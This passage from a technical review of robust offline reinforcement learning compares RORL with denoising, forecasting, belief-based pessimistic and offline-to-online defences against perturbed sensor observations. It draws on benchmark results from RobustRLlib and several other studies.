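Attacking all the methods with a critic that belongs to none of them would allow a cleaner comparison. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) proposes a "robust critic attack" for offline learning that uses a separate, higher-quality Q-function. Applying the same attack of this kind to RORL, EDAC and a full-sized SAC-N would show how much each method's min-Q score depends on its own critics.

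### RORL in RobustRLlib

Some later work uses RORL as a component. For example, *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) gives corrected observations to several policies, including RORL. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, provides a broader test. It reimplements 17 robust methods and six standard ones, and covers 273 test conditions, including changes to a robot's body, motors, sensors and timing.

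RORL is one of 12 offline methods in the library. The others include IQL, methods that learn a model of the environment, and a method that trains IQL against a learned observation adversary. EDAC and SAC-N are missing, so the benchmark is not enough to determine how RORL compares with other ensemble methods.

The reimplementation also differs from the version that Yang and colleagues attacked. For Hopper, the main differences are:

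| | Attack study of 2022 | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | medium, from D4RL | medium, from the newer Minari collection |
| Smoothing radius for policy and critics | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Imitation of recorded actions | no | yes, after 20,000 updates |
| Random noise | uniform, up to 0.3 | uniform up to 0.1, and two kinds of Gaussian noise |
| Action-difference attack | radii up to 0.3 | radii of 0.02 and 0.05 |
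| Min-Q attack | yes | no |
| Seeds and episodes per condition | 4 and 10 | 5 and 20 |

The smoothing radii match those of Yang and colleagues' clean benchmark, so Chen and colleagues did not test the version prepared for large attacks. The added imitation term pulls the policy towards the recorded actions, and the medium Hopper data in Minari are good enough that copying them earns a high score. A strong result in this benchmark may therefore reflect imitation as well as conservative smoothing.

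The largest comparison in the benchmark covers 20 online and offline methods under 220 conditions. Half of the conditions apply to the offline methods, on six tasks: the three locomotion robots, a hand that opens a door, a maze and a lunar lander. The conditions change gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, engine power or wind, or disturb the actions directly. None of them changes the observation, so RORL's results show its robustness to disturbances it was not designed for.

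Across these conditions, the robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe.

A smaller set of tests on Hopper runs each policy under 20 conditions, five of which introduce observation errors: three kinds of random noise and the action-difference attack at two radii. Under observation errors, the best online method was a policy with memory trained against a learned adversary. The best offline method varied with the type of disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is designed for does not reliably predict where it performs best.

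They also compared robust methods with the ordinary algorithms on which they build. The average gain was 5.5 or 6.6 points for the two groups of online methods, but smaller for the offline groups:

| Offline group | Methods compared | Gain over base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed learning objective | 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Changed or added training data | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
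| Generative model of future states | 3 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gains. A fixed dataset may contain few situations that resemble the disturbances, and the caution that prevents inflated values may also limit how much a robust method can improve results.

These figures provide little evidence about RORL itself. Chen and colleagues left it out of this comparison because the library has no matching base algorithm. The natural baseline would have been SAC-N with ten critics, trained on the same data and with the same imitation term. Without it, the benchmark cannot separate the effect of conservative smoothing from that of the ensemble.

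The benchmark does offer some support for RORL. Chen and colleagues call RORL the strongest robust offline algorithm they tested, and they chose it, along with the best online method, for tests that combine several disturbances.

The Hopper test varies friction, mass and motor strength, pushes the robot's torso, adds noise to the torques and delays every action by one or two control steps. A second test uses Pusher, in which a robot arm must push an object to a goal. It adds sensor noise, moves the goal, and changes the arm's physics and control timing. Under the combined disturbances, both algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

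Changes to the physics lowered scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, although one control step lasts only 8 milliseconds.

Delaying an action has the same effect as giving the policy an old observation, which is a form of state perturbation. RORL's policy reads only the current observation, so if its action arrives one step late, the robot does what the policy would have chosen for the previous state. The size of the perturbation is how much the state has changed in the meantime. Joint velocities can change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and such a change may be far larger than the radius of 0.005 within which RORL trained its policy to act smoothly.

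## Defences that reconstruct the true state or keep training online

A policy trained with RORL acts on every reading as if it were correct. Other defences estimate the true state before acting, or choose an action acceptable in every state that could have produced the reading. Others keep training the policy after it starts acting in the environment.

### Pessimism about values and pessimism about states

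SAC-N, PBRL and RORL are pessimistic about values, giving low estimates to actions with little data behind them. An agent can also be pessimistic about the state by considering every true state that could have produced its observation and judging each action by its lowest value across those states.

The two can recommend different actions. Suppose the robot near the cliff reads a distance of 1.02 metres, and the true distance is either 1.02 or 0.98. Its logs contain a lot of driving, a little braking and no swerving. Swerving would in fact send it over the edge, but the critics do not know this:

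| Action | Mean estimate at 1.02 m | Mean estimate at 0.98 m | Standard deviation across critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake | 95 | 95 | 20 |
| Swerve | 120 | 120 | 60 |

An agent that is pessimistic only about values subtracts one standard deviation from each mean at the observed distance. It gets 99 for driving on, 75 for braking and 60 for swerving, so it drives on, and it falls if the true distance is 0.98. An agent that is pessimistic only about the state takes the lower mean in each row. It gets 0, 95 and 120 for the same actions, so it swerves and falls at either distance. An agent that is pessimistic about both gets −1, 75 and 60, so it brakes.

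RORL's smoothing keeps the actions at 1.02 and 0.98 metres similar, but no term in its losses trains the policy to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome across the two.

Pessimism about the state also depends on accurate value estimates. If the logs stop at 1.02 metres and the critics wrongly assign a value of 100 to driving on at 0.98 metres, the worst case looks harmless and the robot drives on.

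### Removing the error before the policy acts

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, place a denoiser between the sensors and an offline policy, which stays unchanged. DMBP stands for "diffusion model-based predictor". During training, it takes a recorded state s and adds Gaussian noise:

s̃ = √ᾱ × s + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

A network learns to predict the noise from s̃, the previous action, the four previous states and the noise level. In use, it starts from the sensor reading and removes the predicted noise in up to ten small steps. It averages the results of 50 parallel runs and passes the average to the policy.

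DMBP trains only on weak noise because it corrects an existing reading, whereas image generators start from pure noise. Under the published schedule, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.01 after one step and 0.16 after ten.

Suppose the recent movement of a knee predicts an angle of 28°, with a standard deviation of 1°, and the sensor reads 30°. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 2°, an ideal denoiser weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

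(28/1² + 30/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 28.4°

The policy then acts on an error of about 0.4° instead of 2°, provided that the movement predicted the angle correctly.

When DMBP is in use, the "previous states" it receives are its own earlier estimates, so one error can lead to another. Ordinary diffusion training supplies the true history, so it doesn't prepare the network for these errors. Yang and Xu instead train on several consecutive steps and feed the network's own estimates back into the history. On the expert Hopper data, errors built up badly when training covered a single step, and performance levelled off at six steps.

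### DMBP with RORL and other policies

Yang and Xu tested DMBP with five offline methods, including RORL. The table gives their normalized scores, averaged over the expert and medium-replay data for all three robots. The second figure in each pair is the score with DMBP. TD3+BC is an actor-critic method with an added imitation term, and Diffusion QL uses a diffusion model as its policy.

| Policy | No perturbation | Uniform noise | Action difference | Min-Q |
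|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 89.1 | 61.6 → 82.0 | 30.0 → 74.4 | 57.1 → 72.3 |
| TD3+BC | 87.7 | 45.6 → 79.0 | 15.6 → 61.1 | 37.6 → 81.9 |
| Diffusion QL | 90.7 | 51.4 → 84.1 | 19.5 → 54.5 | 51.9 → 67.0 |
| RORL | 97.0 | 69.2 → 83.2 | 44.8 → 74.6 | 65.9 → 79.3 |

Without DMBP, RORL has the highest average in every column, which independently supports conservative smoothing. DMBP improves RORL's average under every attack, but it helps the other policies more, so most of RORL's lead disappears. Under the action-difference attack, CQL with DMBP does as well as RORL with DMBP.

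These radii do not correspond to those in the RORL experiments, because Yang and Xu perturb the raw observations by 0.05 to 0.15, whereas RORL's radii are fractions of each sensor's standard deviation. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians and a joint speed has a standard deviation of 5, a raw error of 0.1 is a quarter of a standard deviation for the angle but a fiftieth for the speed.

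Yang and Xu, who present DMBP, object that smooth policies are overcautious and sensitive to the scale of the noise. Their results support only the second objection. RORL has the highest unperturbed average of the five methods, so it does not seem overcautious. But on the expert HalfCheetah data, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces its score from 108.5 to 15.4. Adding DMBP raises the score to 55.7.

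The denoiser works much better with varied data. On the medium-replay datasets, RORL with DMBP averages 83.4 under the action-difference attack, close to its unperturbed 86.2. On the expert datasets it averages 65.7, compared with 107.9 without perturbations. Expert data contain almost only good strides, so there are probably too few stumbles for the network to learn to reconstruct them. On the expert Hopper data, DMBP lowered RORL's score under the min-Q attack from 79.8 to 59.4, though both figures vary widely between runs.

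The attacks took the defence into account. At each step, the attacker drew 20 false readings at random, passed each through DMBP and kept the one whose denoised version did the most harm. This search was weak because it used only 20 samples and no gradient steps.

DMBP can also fill in missing sensor readings. It keeps the readings that are still available, generates the rest in 100 diffusion steps and repeatedly adjusts the two parts to fit each other. Yang and Xu tested this by hiding one to five numbers in the observation. With medium-replay data, CQL and RORL lost little of their score when DMBP filled the gaps. Smoothing offers no comparable protection, because when a reading suddenly becomes zero, the error can be far larger than any smoothing radius used in training.

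### Errors that stay the same

DMBP relies on a mismatch between the reading and the recent motion. A sensor that always reads 2° too high creates no such mismatch once the history contains the same error.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* studies a hidden offset added to the observations. The offset stays fixed within an episode but changes between episodes, as it might if someone recalibrated a robot every morning. The offsets follow real data, such as electricity demand and exchange rates, scaled to the range of the states, so they can be far larger than RORL's smoothing radii.

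DMBP needs a correct initial state, and in the experiments it did poorly when simply applied without one. Yang and Xu's derivation assumes that the first state is known exactly, and in their tests with missing sensors they hid nothing until the second step.

Users also have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise. In the knee example, a denoiser set for sensor noise of 0.5° would estimate 29.6° instead of 28.4°, leaving most of the error. In the forecasting experiments, the best setting assumed noise of 0.15 in a medium maze, 0.25 in a large maze and 0.5 in one of the AntMaze tasks. The researchers found these values by trying several at test time, which a user with only a dataset could not do.

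The study's own method, FORL, uses changes in the observation, which a constant offset does not affect. If a robot in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A diffusion model generates positions that fit the recent movements, and a general-purpose forecasting model predicts the offset from the offsets in past episodes. For each number in the observation, FORL takes the forecast closest to one of the generated positions.

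With RORL as the policy, the average scores over five series of offsets were:

| Correction | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| Average forecast | 62.8 | 21.6 |
| Average forecast, then DMBP | 64.8 | 18.4 |
| FORL | 97.0 | 71.9 |

RORL alone did much better in the medium maze than TD3+BC, IQL or Diffusion QL, which scored about 10 or less, but it did no better in the large maze. FORL worked best with RORL, so a robust policy still helped after FORL had removed most of the error.

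However, FORL needs a record of the true offsets in earlier episodes. Without it, the diffusion model can still generate candidate positions, but this version scored 57.1 in the medium maze and only 9.8 in the large one with Diffusion QL as the policy.

### Acting for the worst possible state

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use pessimism about the state directly. Given a reading ŝ, their agent chooses

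π(ŝ) = argmax over a of [min over s̄ in B(ŝ) of Q(s̄, a)]

where B(ŝ) contains every state within ε of the reading. During training, a simulated attacker picks the reading that leads to the worst action, and the Bellman target uses the action the agent would take under that attack.

Considering every state in the ball is often too cautious, so the agent keeps a smaller set of possible states, called its belief. Suppose the knee sensor reads 30° and can be wrong by up to 2°, so the true angle is between 28° and 32°. If the next torque moves the knee by exactly 5°, the new angle is between 33° and 37°. A second reading of 34° would allow 32° to 36°, so the belief narrows to the overlap, 33° to 36°.

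A second reading of 35° would not have narrowed the possibilities, because it is consistent with the first. An attacker who varies the error therefore reveals information to the agent. If the error is constant or zero, the agent remains as uncertain as before.

Computing such sets exactly is impractical with many continuous sensors. One version of the method, BP-DQN, approximates them with a recurrent network that tracks a collection of possible states. For camera images, DP-DQN generates possible true images with a diffusion model.

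Sun and Zheng compared both with SA-DQN, an online Q-learning method with a smoothing penalty. In a small navigation task with an error limit of 0.5, BP-DQN scored 176 under a gradient attack, while SA-DQN scored −100. The agent scored −71 with only the worst-case rule and 46 with only the belief, so the two parts worked much better together.

In the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, nearly all the benefit came from the diffusion model. Under a learned adversary that could change each pixel by up to 15/255, DP-DQN scored 18.8 with the diffusion model alone and 19.3 with the worst-case rule added, while SA-DQN scored −20. Smoothing did slightly better when the errors were small, with SA-DQN scoring a perfect 21 at 1/255 and DP-DQN scoring 19.9.

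A theorem bounds the loss from pessimism, but the bound multiplies the error's effect by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 at γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state, so it does not apply to the cliff.

### Learned values or the decision rule?

Sun and Zheng's agent considers the worst case both when learning values and when acting. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) separated the two in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They trained one set of values with the worst-case target and another with the ordinary target, collecting the data for both with attacked observations and worst-case actions. They then tested each set with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary greedy rule, which picks the highest-valued action for the observation.

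One test used a grid of 25 cells. The agent lost 1 point for each step, earned 10 for reaching gold and lost 10 for hitting a bomb. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The other test used a continuous version of the grid.

| Target in training | Rule at test time | 25-cell grid, worst result per run | Continuous grid, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −744 | 0.8 |
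| Worst-case | Greedy | −976 | −15.4 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | −848 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | Greedy | −950 | −17.0 |

On the continuous grid, the test-time rule provides all of the benefit, although this comparison covers only five training runs. On the 25-cell grid, both parts help, and combining them works best.

Episodes last at most 100 steps on the continuous grid but up to 1,000 on the smaller one. The agent loses a point at every step, so an attacker on the smaller grid can push the score very low by trapping it in a loop. The worst-case rule averaged −687 there even without an attacker, and about 70% of those episodes ran to the limit. The greedy rule, using the same values, typically scored about 7. With only 25 cells, an error of one cell is large, and the agent could rarely rule out being next to the bomb. In 268 of 500 runs, the lowest score came from the episodes without an attack.

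The evidence is clearer on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Venkatesh and colleagues changed only the decision rule of networks that had no robust training. With the new rule, the agents kept the maximum score of 500 under both random noise and a sampled attack, while the greedy rule scored 291 and 300 respectively. These scores are for small errors of at most 0.05 per sensor, and the protection weakened at larger errors.

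The worst-case rule adds computation to every decision. It took 2.3 times as long as the greedy rule on the continuous grid and 34 times as long on CartPole, though still only 1.1 milliseconds. But the CartPole search covered just 16 possible states, from two values for each of four sensors. The same search would cover 2,048 states for Hopper and 131,072 for Walker2d, and it would have to compare continuous torques instead of a short list of actions.

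Both studies developed their methods for online training, with access to the true state and an undisturbed environment. Sun and Zheng leave offline learning to future work. The CartPole result suggests that the rule could be added to critics trained on a fixed dataset. However, the belief on CartPole used the exact equations of motion, which an offline user would have to learn from data. The rule also needs reliable values at every possible state, including those the dataset doesn't cover. RORL's critics are natural candidates because they train on perturbed states, but neither study tried them.

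### Fine-tuning with RO2O

Wen, Yu and colleagues introduced RO2O, short for "Robust Offline-to-Online", in 2023. Its offline stage resembles RORL's, with an ensemble of critics and smoothing over perturbed states. The policy then acts in the environment, and training continues on the new transitions with the same objective, which avoids an abrupt change that could lower performance when online training begins.

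New experience can correct mistakes that RORL's penalty misses. For example, the critics may all mistakenly assign a similarly high value to driving on at 0.98 metres. If the robot continues training, it drives on, falls and records the result, and the estimate moves towards 0.

RO2O gives up the main safety advantage of a fixed dataset because the agent can fall during online fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in a simulator helps only if an accurate one exists.

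"Robust" in RO2O's name refers mainly to handling the change from old data to new data. A policy fine-tuned with accurate sensors learns more about the environment but nothing about false readings, so smoothing still has to protect against those. If the sensors are faulty during fine-tuning, the new records are wrong too. For example, a robot that falls at 0.98 metres while its sensor reads 1.02 would record a fall at 1.02 metres, which is a safe distance.

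### Data, computing cost and kinds of error

| Method | Data needed | Work for each decision | Errors it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | separate transitions | one pass through the policy | small errors of any pattern |
| DMBP | recorded sequences | up to ten denoising steps on 50 copies, then the policy | errors that do not fit the recent motion; missing sensors |
| FORL | recorded sequences and past offsets | a set of diffusion samples, then the policy | offsets that persist through an episode |
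| Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning | online interaction with true states | belief update and worst-case search | errors within a limit, if the belief is accurate |
| RO2O | a dataset and new interaction | one pass through the policy | gaps in the dataset; small errors, through smoothing |

RORL needs the least computation to run of the methods that require no new interaction, and it is the only one that works without a history. Errors in earlier estimates therefore cannot affect it, but it also cannot detect that a knee reading has jumped by 4° in one step. The denoisers can, but an attacker can respond by making false readings consistent over time, as some diffusion-generated attacks on camera images already do.

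DMBP can be added to a RORL policy without retraining it, so a user with enough computing time can use both. However, *ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP corrects errors only at test time and assumes clean training data. If a sensor was already faulty when the dataset was collected, the denoiser would learn to reproduce the fault.
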